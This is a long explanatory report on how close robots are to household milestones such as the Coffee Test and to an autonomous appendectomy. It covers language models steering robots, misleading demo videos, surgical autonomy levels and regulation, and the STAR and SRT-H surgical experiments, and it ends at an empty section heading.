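Rivière and Denain defined cooking as making a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, then learning similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. They found robots that had grilled meat, made an omelette and spread a peanut butter sandwich. People had already peeled and cut the ingredients for the robot that grilled meat. Apart from specialised kitchen appliances, no robot had made pasta or a salad, and none had tried to learn similar recipes from so few demonstrations. They acknowledge that the low rating is partly a result of this demanding definition.

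Cleaning a kitchen ranked one stage higher. The task was defined as running the dishwasher, putting clean items away and wiping the cooking surfaces. A humanoid from the company Figure loaded and unloaded dishes, added detergent and started the dishwasher, but did not handle small cutlery. Physical Intelligence's robots wiped surfaces and stored items in cabinets and drawers. No robot had done all three. Tidying a bedroom reached the middle stage mainly because of π0.5, which had put things away, collected laundry and made beds in unfamiliar homes, although it often failed on the first try.

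The Coffee Test was not among the 14 tasks. Rivière and Denain's reasoning about cooking would probably have placed it in the early research stage, because robots had performed many of the steps but had not met the requirement that makes the task hard. Watering plants is perhaps the closest match for the steps that involve water. In one demonstration, a humanoid picked up a watering can and poured, but spilled some of the water on the leaves and the floor. These low ratings agree with an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks, reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026).

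Rivière and Denain identify transfer as the main bottleneck. A warehouse operator can arrange the building around a robot and keep it that way, so a narrow skill may be enough. A home keeps changing, and its owner would not want to retrain a robot after buying new pans. In most demonstrations Rivière and Denain reviewed, the robot had trained for a specific task in a specific setting, and they advise readers not to assume transfer unless it has been explicitly shown. Even for laundry and tidying, where robots had worked in new homes, two problems remained open: adapting to the controls of new appliances and coping with objects in unexpected states, such as a plate with dried food or a nearly full dishwasher.

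Both problems arise in making coffee, for example when yesterday's grounds are still in the filter. Rivière and Denain also wrote that robots had shown only limited interactions with kitchen appliances other than dishwashers. The espresso robot is an exception, but it operated a machine that it had practised with, so it doesn't show whether a robot can use an unfamiliar one.

They were less worried about speed because a household robot can work while its owner does something else, even though robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Navigation was also further along than handling objects, with robots already delivering food and moving through hospitals. Navigation requires less precision, since a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

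### Language models at the controls

A general-purpose language model is trained on text about far more coffee machines than a robot company could buy. If it could control a robot, or supervise a program that does, some of that knowledge might transfer to unfamiliar kitchens. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Anthropic with twelve models from several companies, varying how each one controlled the robot.

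In the most relevant test, the models controlled a simulated arm in a kitchen, with tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. After each movement, the model received images and force readings from the gripper, then chose the next movement. Each model had 200 trials across 40 tasks. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored highest. Newer models were better at reaching for objects and gripping them, but they still rarely finished the tasks.

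This was partly because the models had trouble locating things precisely. The researchers added a small red cross to the gripper's camera image, and the model could move the cross to get the name and distance of whatever lay under it. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects made little difference, even though they contained similar information.

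The models did much better when they supervised MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model already trained to move the arm. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. But on the standard 40 tasks, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than two older models from the same family because it changed or replaced MolmoAct's proposed movements too often.

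Some language models did improve on MolmoAct's performance on three new tasks that it couldn't do at all, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of the attempts. There were only 36 trials per model, and Berman and colleagues describe the gain as small. Even so, this result is more informative for the Coffee Test, where a robot's existing skills will often not quite fit the kitchen. A good supervisor would have to notice when the robot's hand movements aren't working and otherwise leave them alone.

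The researchers also let models steer a real four-legged robot around an office. The robot could already walk, so the model only had to choose the direction and speed. The models could find a table marked with a large blue cross, though many stopped short of it. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast headed for the table's reflection in a glass door, and people had to stop the robot. Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that a small bin was out of the way, then steered the robot into it and dragged it for a couple of metres. No model completed a loop of the office corridors using vision alone. The models missed turnings or wrongly judged that they had gone down a corridor.

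These failures resemble the wrong turns in Phil's flat, but here a robot carried out the instructions, so no person was quietly correcting the mistakes. The failures also come from particular models, none newer than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The tests left out Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which Phil's readers tried. In simulation, telling a model which way the robot was facing improved its navigation in every configuration, so simple additions to the robot may fix some of the problems before the models improve.

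### How a video can mislead

Most people will learn about a coffee-making robot from a video, and even a genuine video can mislead. The most obvious problem is that a person may be controlling the robot off camera. Rivière and Denain judged that a video from the company 1X of a humanoid watering plants did not appear to show an autonomous robot. Other robots need human help only some of the time. Loki Robotics, whose cleaning robots had worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses, acknowledged that many unusual situations required teleoperation. A clip from one of those shifts could accurately show a robot working alone but omit the times when a person had to take control.

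Short, edited videos can hide a robot's failures. If a robot succeeds in one attempt out of ten, a company that films 20 independent attempts has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of recording at least one success, which it can then publish. Cuts within an attempt can also remove a dropped spoon or a person stepping in to straighten the mug. Rivière and Denain therefore gave weight to an uncut, hour-long video in which Figure's humanoid sorted packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%. The robot occasionally struggled and recovered, which a short clip would not have shown.

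Speeding up a video makes a robot look more fluent than it is. Recordings of bedroom tidying often ran at up to ten times normal speed. A video of a robot putting earphones into their case varied in speed, which made it hard to compare the robot with a person. Physical Intelligence had good reason to use time-lapse for runs that lasted hours, but viewers can't see hesitations or small corrections in a time-lapse.

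Rehearsal is harder to spot because nothing in the video has to be fake. When Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door, it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole. Rivière and Denain took this as a sign that it had trained on that lock. In another demonstration, a robot positioned planks for a shelf, but the last plank had special handles and a person drove all the screws. A coffee video could include similar help, such as a mug with an easy-to-grip handle, a machine with its lid already open or a counter where the robot has practised for weeks.

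A convincing video of the Coffee Test would run uncut and at normal speed from the front door to the served cup, and be filmed in the home of someone unconnected with the team. Evidence that nobody was operating the robot from another room would help. The team should also publish how many homes it tried and what happened in each.

### Checking the robots against the eight steps

None of the three research teams claims that its robot passed the Coffee Test. The table compares the test's eight steps with what ELLMER, π0.5 and the espresso robot did. π0.5's chores did not include making coffee, but they required some of the same skills.

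| Step | ELLMER | π0.5 | Espresso robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the home | No | No | No |
| Find the kitchen | No, the arm stayed in one place | No test of searching a home for a room | No, the arms stayed in one place |
| Identify the coffee maker | Recognised a kettle, with no machine to find | No | Used a machine from its training |
| Find coffee and a filter | Took coffee from a jar, used no filter | Opened drawers in new homes, but did not look for coffee | Took beans from a grinder, used the machine's own portafilter |
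| Find a mug | Yes, and could open a drawer to look | Handled dishes in new homes | Brought a cup to the machine |
| Add water | Poured hot water from a kettle | No | Not one of the listed steps |
| Load and brew | Mixed coffee and water in the mug | No | Yes, with more than 90% success for the whole drink |
| Pour and serve | Did not carry the coffee to another room | No | Served the cup within reach of its arms |

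No robot in the table started at a front door or carried a hot drink through a home. Nor can the robots' abilities simply be combined. The espresso robot would need wheels, and would then have to position itself in a kitchen where nobody had measured the distances.

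## What an autonomous appendectomy would require

Staff would bring the robot a patient who was already asleep and put the instruments within reach, so it would not have to find the right room or search the cupboards, as it would in the coffee test. Surgeons also follow an established order: they enter the abdomen, find the appendix, free it, seal its blood supply, close and cut its base, remove it, check for bleeding and close the incisions. *Risk factors for serious morbidity, prolonged length of stay and hospital readmission*, a study of 4,618 laparoscopic appendectomies in Poland, reports a median operating time of 55 minutes. Surgeons still in training performed 44% of the operations.

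### From the first incision to the last stitch

The surgeon has to make the first opening without a camera inside the patient. *Single-instrument intracorporeal ligation versus polymer clip closure of the appendiceal stump* (2026) describes a typical approach. The surgeon makes a 1.5-centimetre incision above the navel, inserts a port (a short tube for instruments), inflates the abdomen with gas and puts a camera through the port. Tilting the patient head down and to the left lets the bowel slide away from the appendix. The instruments go through two more ports, one low on the left and one above the pubic bone.

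During the first incision, the surgeon must judge when the last layer of the abdominal wall has given way and whether bowel is stuck to the other side. *Laparoscopic appendectomy as the gold standard* (Schildberg, Weber et al., 2025) analysed billing records for 31,988 patients in 68 German hospitals. The odds of dying in hospital were almost four times as high if the surgeon had accidentally injured a blood vessel or an organ, though this includes injuries at any stage of the operation.

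To find the appendix, the surgeon moves loops of small intestine aside and follows the large intestine to its first part, the caecum. The appendix hangs from the caecum but can point in almost any direction. *Prevalence of Retrocaecal Appendix among Patients with Appendicitis*, a study from Nepal, reports that the appendix lay behind the caecum in 36% of 264 patients and ranged from 1.7 to 14.7 centimetres in length. *Variation in Anatomical Position of Vermiform Appendix among Iranian Population* reports that it lay there in only 7% of 200 bodies.

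Some of that gap may come from the disease itself. *Small Intestine and Vermiform Appendix Lengths in Healthy Adults* (2026) reports the position in 4% of healthy organ donors, compared with 25% to 79% in groups of patients with appendicitis, and suggests that this position may make appendicitis more likely. If so, a robot trained only on healthy anatomy would have encountered too few hard cases. *MINILAPAROSCOPIC APPENDECTOMY* reports that surgeons sometimes have to free the right side of the colon to see the whole of an appendix in this position.

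Next, the surgeon frees the appendix from anything it has stuck to, pulling with one instrument and cutting with the other. The surgeon must tell inflamed appendix from inflamed bowel and know how hard to pull. Pierre Dupont, a professor of surgery at Harvard Medical School, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Dr. Robot will see you now?* that experienced clinicians have a mental model of how hard they can squeeze tissue and how it will deform when they pull or cut it. Engineers find soft tissue much harder to model than bone, which keeps its shape and stays in place.

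The artery that supplies the appendix runs through a fold of fatty tissue called the mesoappendix. Surgeons usually start cutting this fold near the base of the appendix. But *Mesoappendix position variations in laparoscopic appendicectomy* (2025) describes cases where the fold hid the base, so the surgeons started halfway along or near the tip. In those patients, a robot with a fixed sequence of movements would cut without being able to see the base.

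*Techniques for mesoappendix transection and appendix resection* (Bass, Kaplan et al., 2023) followed 3,768 patients at 71 centres in 14 countries. In cases where the method was recorded, surgeons divided the mesoappendix, the fold of tissue that carries the appendix's blood supply, with an electric current 69% of the time and with ultrasonic or similar sealing devices in the rest. After adjustment for differences between patients, the sealing devices were associated with a 42% lower rate of complications, but surgeons chose the device themselves, so the patients may have differed in other ways. The *Swedish national guidelines for diagnosis and management of acute appendicitis* (2025) report no major clinical advantage for any method, so engineers could probably pick whichever tool a robot controls best.

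Closing and cutting the base of the appendix requires the most precision. A leak there lets bowel contents into the abdomen. According to the Swedish guidelines, a stump longer than 5 millimetres can also become inflamed later. Bass and colleagues found that surgeons used loops of thread, staplers and clips in roughly similar numbers. In *A randomized clinical trial of technical modifications of appendix stump closure*, the surgeons placed two loops or clips on the base and a third on the part they were about to remove, which kept both cut ends shut.

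Using the loop can take a lot of coordination. *A six-step approach to easy Endoloop® application during laparoscopic appendicectomy* (Lim, Dosis and Lim, 2024) describes a technique in which the surgeon passes a gripping instrument through the loop, pulls the loop back into its port and takes hold of the tip of the appendix. The surgeon then moves both instruments at once to slide the loop over the appendix. The loop is out of the camera's view for part of this time. A robotics team would have good reason to use a stapler instead, because it closes and cuts in one action and is the preferred option in the Swedish guidelines when the base is thick and inflamed.

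The surgeon then puts the appendix in a plastic bag, which keeps infected tissue off the wound, and pulls it out through a port. Before closing, the surgeon checks for leaks from the stump and for bleeding. Bleeding after the operation is rare, with ten cases among 3,729 patients in the data from Bass and colleagues, so a robot could complete a hundred operations without its makers learning whether it can detect bleeding. Finally, the surgeon lets out the gas, withdraws the ports and stitches the skin.

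### How patients differ, and when to stop

In 27% of the German patients, the appendix had burst, an abscess had formed or inflammation had spread through the abdomen. These patients are much more likely to need conversion, which means the surgeon gives up on the small incisions and opens the abdomen. The conversion rates calculated from Schildberg and colleagues' figures are 0.7% for uncomplicated operations begun laparoscopically, 9.5% for complicated ones and 14.5% for those with widespread inflammation. Surgeons also commonly convert because of scar tissue from earlier surgery or bleeding they can't control through the ports.

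Surgeons had to convert 2.9% of all the German operations and 6.4% of the Polish ones. *Controversies and Future Directions in Management of Acute Appendicitis* (2024) gives a range of 5% to 10%, while Austin and Farrell (2025), in *Is Tradition Slowing Transition from Laparoscopy to Robotics for Appendicitis?*, cite a rate of 0.91% from two experienced surgeons at a single centre. Complication rates also vary, partly because researchers count different things. The rate was 6.7% in Poland and 4.0% in Germany, where the researchers looked for twelve particular complications in hospital records. Bass and colleagues counted any complication within 30 days and found a rate of about 12.6%. In Germany, only 47 of the 31,988 patients, or about 0.15%, died in hospital.

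A robot built for keyhole surgery probably could not perform an open appendectomy, so if one became necessary, a surgeon would have to finish the operation and the attempt would not count toward the milestone. Choosing easy patients, such as healthy young adults who have had symptoms for less than a day, would not rule this out. The Swedish guidelines warn that no method can reliably distinguish complicated from uncomplicated appendicitis in advance, so even a carefully chosen patient might turn out to have a burst appendix.

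Under the Swedish guidelines, surgeons who unexpectedly find a large inflamed mass should stop, leave the appendix in place and treat the patient with antibiotics. Operating on an abscess leads to conversion in about 10% of cases, removal of part of the colon in another 10%, and incomplete removal of the appendix in 13%. A robot that stopped in such a case would have made a better decision than one that carried on, but it could not reach the milestone. Dupont said a robot must be able to recognise when it is "out of its depth", which he described as an open research problem.

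Surgeons sometimes remove a healthy or mildly abnormal appendix while operating on something else, which is much easier than an emergency appendectomy. Arang and El Boghdady (2023), in *Robotic Appendicectomy*, reviewed 174 appendectomies performed with surgeon-steered robots, of which only 12 were emergencies. In one group, the appendectomies were an extra step in gynaecological operations and took 3.4 minutes on average in the ten cases the surgeons timed. Four emergency operations with another robot took 80 to 135 minutes each. An autonomous robot that did the 3.4-minute version would remove a human appendix but skip most of what makes the operation hard. A forecast question about this milestone should therefore specify an inflamed appendix.

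The small number of robotic appendectomies also limits the data available for training. A surgeon-steered robot can record the exact movements that imitation learning requires, but only 50 of 49,850 keyhole appendectomies in an American database used a robot, according to Austin and Farrell. Arang and El Boghdady cite average costs of $13,210 with a robot and $7,709 without, so hospitals have little reason to produce more recordings. Videos of ordinary keyhole appendectomies are plentiful, but they don't record the force or exact movements of the surgeon's hands.

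### Levels of autonomy

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy, modelled on those for self-driving cars.

| Level | Who does what | Example in surgery |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | A surgeon steers the instruments from a console |
| 1: Robot assistance | A person has continuous control, with some mechanical guidance from the robot | The robot resists when the surgeon moves toward a forbidden area |
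| 2: Task autonomy | A person starts a specific task and the robot carries it out | The surgeon indicates where stitches should go and the robot sews |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies and a person selects or approves one | The robot proposes where to cut and waits for the surgeon's approval |
| 4: High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" operates while a senior surgeon supervises |
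| 5: Full autonomy | No person is needed | A "robotic surgeon" performs an entire operation |

A later version, in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), starts at Level 1 and puts surgeon-steered robots there, whereas Yang and colleagues put them at Level 0. Researchers also disagree about the higher levels. Some orthopaedic robots mill bone by themselves after a surgeon has approved the plan. Lee and colleagues place one of these at Level 3, but *Surgery 4.0* (2026) describes the same kind of milling as a Level 4 action. A headline about "Level 4 surgery" could therefore refer to a robot that follows a fixed plan to mill a bone that doesn't move.

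Asking who made each decision is more informative. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes an international technical report that divides autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. When a robot cuts along a line the surgeon has marked, the surgeon generates and selects the option, and the robot only executes it. This is Level 2 autonomy, which falls well short of an autonomous appendectomy because the surgeon has already decided which tissue is safe to cut.

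A robot that performs every step while a surgeon watches is at Level 4 if it also makes the decisions, such as where to start on the mesoappendix and whether to stop. If it needs the surgeon's approval before each cut, it is closer to Level 3, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it reaches the milestone. The surgeon could prevent a serious injury by rejecting a proposed cut into the bowel, and an observer would see only that the operation went well.

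The robot would be at Level 5 if no surgeon were present and nobody were supervising by video. Even then the fit is imperfect, because Yang and colleagues suggest that Level 5 could mean the ability to do everything a general surgeon does, and a robot that could only remove appendixes would fall short of that. The milestone doesn't require Level 5, since a surgeon may stand by with a stop button.

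### Whether diagnosis, anaesthesia and setup count

An appendectomy should count as autonomous even if the robot does not give the anaesthetic. An anaesthetist does this for human surgeons too, and people still credit the surgeon with the whole operation. The same is true of the blood tests and scans that lead to the diagnosis.

But some of the diagnosis happens during the operation. Bass and colleagues report that laboratory examination found a normal appendix in 3.5% of patients and a tumour in 1.5%. A surgeon who finds a healthy appendix has to look for another cause of the pain, and one who suspects a tumour may need to perform a different operation. A robot that removes the appendix regardless of its condition would not do this part of the surgeon's job.

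Setup is harder to classify. With today's surgical robots, people at the table usually make the incisions, insert the ports, attach the robot's arms and change its instruments. Cleaning and attaching the arms is preparation, but making the incisions is surgery and carries some of its risks. If people put in the ports and stitched the skin afterwards, the robot would have done six of the eight steps. Newspapers would probably still call this the first autonomous appendectomy, and arguably it would meet the definition used here, because the robot would have removed the appendix itself. A test meant to require the whole operation would need to specify that in its rules.

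### Permission for the first patient

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Lee and colleagues searched its records up to December 2023 and identified 49 surgical robots that the agency had cleared since 2015. They placed 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. The Level 3 robots were for milling bone, taking prostate biopsies and harvesting hair follicles. Since 2015, the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to stress that the surgeon is in direct and continuous control. Lee and colleagues argue that the more autonomous robots no longer fit this description.

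The FDA treated all 49 robots as moderate-risk devices. It cleared 44 of them through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The first robot to perform appendectomies on its own would have no obvious equivalent. Lee and colleagues mention speculation that the FDA might class Level 4 and 5 robots as high-risk and require premarket approval, its most demanding process. Yang and colleagues cite a survey that put the average cost of bringing a device to market at $31 million with 510(k) and $94 million with premarket approval. In the survey, 510(k) took an average of 10 months from the company's filing, and premarket approval took 54 months from its first contact with the agency, so the two times aren't directly comparable.

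The first autonomous appendectomy on a person could take place before the robot is approved for sale, because American researchers can test an unapproved device on patients under an investigational device exemption. If the device poses a significant risk, they need approval from both the FDA and an institutional review board, a committee that checks whether a study is ethical. The team would have to present its results from laboratory and animal tests, explain which patients it would accept and specify when a surgeon would take over.

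In the European Union, companies called notified bodies certify riskier devices for sale, while national authorities and ethics committees decide whether to allow trials. The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts a treatment device in the highest risk class if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how it treats the patient, as in an automatic defibrillator. A robot that examines tissue and decides where to cut would arguably belong in that class. So far, European certification of robots for abdominal surgery has mainly concerned tools that surgeons control. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that Intuitive announced European clearance in September for force feedback on its da Vinci 5, which a surgeon controls.

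The patient also has to consent, possibly while in severe pain and awaiting an emergency operation. There is usually time for a proper conversation, since the Swedish guidelines report no increase in the proportion of burst appendixes when treatment starts up to 24 hours after arrival at the hospital. Explaining the risk to the first patient would be harder, because the robot would never have operated on a person and the alternative would be an operation with a long safety record. To show with 95% confidence that the robot's death rate is no higher than the German 0.15%, a team would need about 2,000 operations in a row without a death (3 ÷ 0.0015).

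Someone has to be liable if the patient is injured. Lee and colleagues observe that with current Level 2 and 3 robots, this burden stays with the surgeon, who reviews the robot's planned actions. Holding the surgeon liable is harder to justify when the robot makes its own decisions and the surgeon has only seconds to object. An injured patient might then have a claim against the manufacturer, the hospital that ran the trial or the supervising surgeon, and the trial agreement would need to specify who pays.

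The FDA regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine. Yang and colleagues argue that a Level 5 robot, and possibly a Level 4 one, would be a device that also practices medicine. They suggest that the FDA could certify the robot's safety while the medical profession licenses it to perform surgery, as it does human surgeons.

For at least the first case, a surgeon would have to be beside the patient, ready to convert at once if an artery bled. The surgeon would need to follow the operation closely enough to notice trouble early, which is difficult for someone with nothing to do for an hour. Yang and colleagues also expect that surgeons' manual skills may decline as robots take over more of the work. If so, the backup surgeon could eventually be someone who rarely performs the operation.

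### Comparison with the Coffee Test

| | Coffee Test | Autonomous appendectomy |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of setting | An unfamiliar home that nobody has prepared | A standard operating theatre but an unfamiliar abdomen |
| Precision | Centimetres when crossing a room, much finer at the machine | Millimetres around the artery and the base of the appendix |
| Cost of failure | Usually a mess, at worst a scald or a fire | Infection, serious bleeding or death |
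| Special equipment | The robot has to use what is in the kitchen | The team chooses every instrument |

The Coffee Test involves far more variety than an appendectomy. A surgical team can turn away patients whose surgery looks difficult, and its robot always works in a roughly known location and searches for a known target.

An autonomous appendectomy would require much greater reliability than making coffee. German surgeons completed about 97% of the appendectomies they began laparoscopically without converting to open surgery. To match that over eight independent steps, a robot would have to succeed at each step 99.6% of the time. Retries would help less than they do in a kitchen, because some surgical errors, such as cutting an artery, can't be undone.

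The consequences of failure also limit how a team can reach a first success. A company could send its coffee robot into 50 homes, fail in 49 and still claim the milestone. No ethics committee would allow a surgical team to work that way, so the first human appendectomy would probably follow a long series of successes on models, dead tissue and animals.

Surgical teams can design their equipment around the robot's weaknesses, for example by using a stapler so the robot doesn't have to handle a loop of thread. The Coffee Test doesn't allow this, because the robot has to use a stranger's coffee machine as it is. The difference could narrow if surgical robots become more like household ones. New Atlas' *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery* describes humanoids that surgeons steered through gallbladder removals on animals. The robots held standard surgical tools fitted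 with adapters, and each weighed 27 kilograms, compared with about 800 for a conventional surgical robot.

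## How far experiments in autonomous surgery have gone

### Stitching pig intestine

Much of the early work on autonomous surgery of soft organs concerned stitching two ends of intestine together. Surgeons do this after removing a diseased piece of bowel, and they call the join an anastomosis. The stitches have to be evenly spaced, because a gap lets bowel contents leak into the abdomen.

In 2016, Shademan, Decker and colleagues reported in *Science Translational Medicine* that the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) had stitched the intestines of living pigs. STAR used a 3D camera and a near-infrared camera that picked up fluorescent markers on the bowel. Folds of bowel look much alike in ordinary camera images, but the markers gave the computer points to track, so it could adjust its plan when the tissue stretched or slid.

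STAR spaced its stitches more evenly than experienced surgeons did. According to *All Research Briefs*, an unsigned summary, the coefficient of variation of the spacing (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.07 for STAR and 0.15 for surgeons stitching by hand. If the stitches were 3 millimetres apart on average, the spacing would typically vary by about 0.2 millimetres for the robot and 0.45 for the surgeons. STAR's joins also withstood more pressure before leaking. But *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*, a review article, notes that the researchers carefully controlled the experimental conditions.

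A laparoscopic version followed in 2022. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that STAR joined the intestines of four pigs and again placed its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons. A neural network worked out where the stitching should start and end, according to *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*.

The colorectal cancer review reports that in the later tests in living animals, STAR placed 66.28% of stitches correctly on the first attempt and averaged 0.34 hesitations per stitch. If stitches were independent, it would have had less than a 2% chance of placing ten in a row without a second try. It could still produce a good join because a robot can usually undo the mistake when it puts a needle in the wrong place.

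*Progress in tension-relieving suturing surgery* describes how STAR measured the thickness and structure of the tissue and proposed where the stitches should go. The surgeon's remaining part was to approve this plan before STAR began sewing. STAR's task started with two ends of bowel ready to join and finished with the last stitch, so it did not have to find or cut out diseased bowel.

### A robot that gives itself instructions

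STAR relied on a model of the tissue and a sequence of actions that engineers had written by hand, so teaching it a different task would have meant rewriting much of this. Axel Krieger, who led the development of STAR at Johns Hopkins University, and his colleagues then tried imitation learning. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting program, which controls a da Vinci surgical robot. The name is short for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer. A transformer is the type of neural network that language models also use. The robot works without fluorescent markers, using ordinary colour video from the camera that surgeons normally use and from two small cameras on the instruments.

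The program has two layers, the upper of which plans in words. Every three seconds, the upper layer processes the five most recent images from the main camera and produces three outputs: the next task, such as "place second clip on left tube", a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs to correct something, and a correction, such as "move right arm to the right". The lower layer receives the correction if the flag is on and the task otherwise. It combines this instruction with the camera images to generate about two seconds of movement for the arms.

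Suppose the robot is about to clip one tube but has closed the clip applier around two. The task stays the same, but the flag comes on and the lower layer receives an instruction to move the instrument a little. Once the instrument is better placed, the flag goes off and the robot tries the clip again. The research group's web page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows the robot recovering from this mistake, from overshooting a tube, and from missing the gallbladder with its gripper.

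Because the instructions are in words, a surgeon who notices a problem can give the robot a spoken correction, which enters the system in the same form as the robot's own corrections. Engineers can also read the instructions to see which layer went wrong.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article about the study, reports that the upper layer identified the right task 97% of the time, set the flag correctly 95% of the time and chose the right one of 18 kinds of correction 70% of the time. With a decision every three seconds, 95% accuracy means about one wrong flag per minute. The robot therefore depends on its mistakes being small and on making another decision before they grow.

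### Eighteen thousand demonstrations

The training data came from 34 pig gallbladders, still attached to the liver, which the researchers bought from a supplier of animal organs. Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) published about 18,000 recorded demonstrations, totaling roughly 20 hours, in *ImitateCholec*. To get so many from 34 organs, the person at the controls repeated each movement many times on the same tissue, using clips that did not latch and stopping the scissors before they closed. The operator left a clip in place or cut the tissue only on the last repetition.

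In about 5,155 of the demonstrations, called recoveries here, the operator deliberately put an instrument in a bad position and then recorded how to get out of it. These give the program examples of unusual situations that imitation learning otherwise handles badly. Krieger said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that predicting the robot's likely mistakes and adding them to the data was probably the most complex part of the work.

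Krieger also said that the method lets a robot learn by watching expert surgeons. But Hansen and colleagues report that two research assistants without clinical jobs recorded the demonstrations, after a surgical resident trained them. Research assistants' time costs less than surgeons' time, which is encouraging for anyone who needs a lot of data. However, one of the two recorded about 94% of the demonstrations, so the robot mostly learned that person's way of clipping and cutting.

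### Which part of the operation the robot did

The gallbladder lies under the liver and connects to the rest of the body by an artery and a duct that carries bile. Krieger divided its removal into roughly three parts: dissection, clipping and cutting the duct and artery, and taking the gallbladder out. The robot did the second part. It gripped the neck of the gallbladder, put three clips on the first tube and cut between them, then did the same with the second tube. It moved its instrument back to a starting position after each clip or cut, and counting these moves, it performed 17 tasks.

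The robot did not remove any gallbladders. When it had finished, someone would still have had to peel the organ off the liver. Several reports claimed more than this. New Atlas wrote that the robot could "extract the gallbladder time and time again", and ZME Science ran the headline *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. In *No Hands on Deck*, an article from a firm of patent attorneys, Quast says the team removed gallbladders from eight pigs. The headline of IBSA Foundation's *Surgical robot removes gallbladder without human help* is also wrong, but the text correctly refers to "a lengthy phase" of the operation.

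People had also used forceps beforehand to clear away the tissue around the duct and the artery until both were plainly visible. Surgeons take great care over this stage, because cutting the wrong duct can injure the patient for life. A stationary third robot arm held the tissue nearly upright, a custom-made rack supported it from below, and a clamp stopped bile from running out. Hansen and colleagues describe this setup for the recordings, and the tests presumably used much the same one. The robot paused during the procedure for people to load clips and to swap the clip applier for scissors, which hardly counts against it because a nurse does the same for human surgeons.

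With those preparations, the robot completed all 17 tasks on all eight gallbladders it had not trained on, without anyone steering or correcting it. Kim and colleagues describe this as "step-level autonomy". Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot also coped when the researchers changed its starting position and when they altered the look of the tissue with blood-like dye. In a small comparison with one surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly but took about 41% longer. Krieger said the team had run it slowly so that someone could step in.

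Two steps of an appendectomy resemble what this robot did. The surgeon seals the appendix's blood supply, then closes and cuts its base. The comparison is fairly close, since surgeons can use clips for the base too. The experiment had no equivalent of the other steps, such as entering the abdomen, finding the appendix and checking for bleeding.

### What eight successes in eight trials show

The 100% success rate comes from only eight trials, so a less reliable robot could easily have achieved it by luck. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time would succeed in all eight trials about once in six experiments.

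To find the lowest success rate p that is reasonably compatible with the result, set the chance of eight successes in a row, p⁸, equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.69

If the true success rate were below 69%, a perfect score would have less than a 5% chance of occurring, so 69% is the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the robot succeeds more than half the time under these conditions, but its true failure rate could still be 30%.

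The robot completed 17 tasks on each organ, or 136 in total, but counting them separately adds no information about how often it would complete the whole phase. The same calculation for single tasks gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/136), or about 97.8%. A full run requires 17 successes in a row, and 0.978¹⁷ is about 69% again.

A team would need 99 successes in a row to show with the same confidence that a robot matches the German surgeons' 97% completion rate for laparoscopic appendectomies. A single failure would raise the number of operations required.

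The bound also applies only to gallbladders like the ones in the test. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the organs they obtained for the recordings because the anatomy was abnormal, for example because the artery branched or crossed the duct. If they selected the eight test organs in the same way, the experiment provides no evidence about abnormal anatomy. A robot that always succeeded with normal anatomy and always failed with abnormal anatomy would then have passed the test, but would fail on about one in ten unselected organs.

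### What a living body adds

The most obvious difference is that a living body moves. The lungs push the liver and bowel up and down, and the bowel also contracts by itself. A patient on a ventilator might take 15 breaths a minute, so an organ can move through its full range during the two seconds of movement that SRT-H's lower layer generates, and a clip aimed at a tube's position at the start could miss.

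None of the 17 tasks includes controlling bleeding. Bleeding hides the tissue and gets worse until someone stops it, so a surgeon has to rinse or suck the blood away, find its source and act quickly. The blood-like dye was a useful test of whether the robot could recognise a gallbladder with an unfamiliar colour, but dye doesn't well up from a cut artery and cover the tube the robot is trying to clip.

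Cutting with an electric current makes smoke, and the warm, moist air in the abdomen can fog the camera lens. During the operation, pulling deforms the tissue, and heat shrinks and discolours it. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a review of autonomous surgery, adds that different organs can have similar textures. It attributes the difficulty of making surgery autonomous more to anatomy than to instruments or technique.

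According to ZME Science, the cameras on SRT-H's instruments were also too bulky to fit through the ports used in keyhole surgery. The team had added them to improve the robot's depth perception, so a version for living patients would need smaller cameras or a way to do without them. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that moving to living bodies "brings several challenges", and Krieger said in July 2025 that living pigs were the next step.

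### Experiments on living animals since 2025

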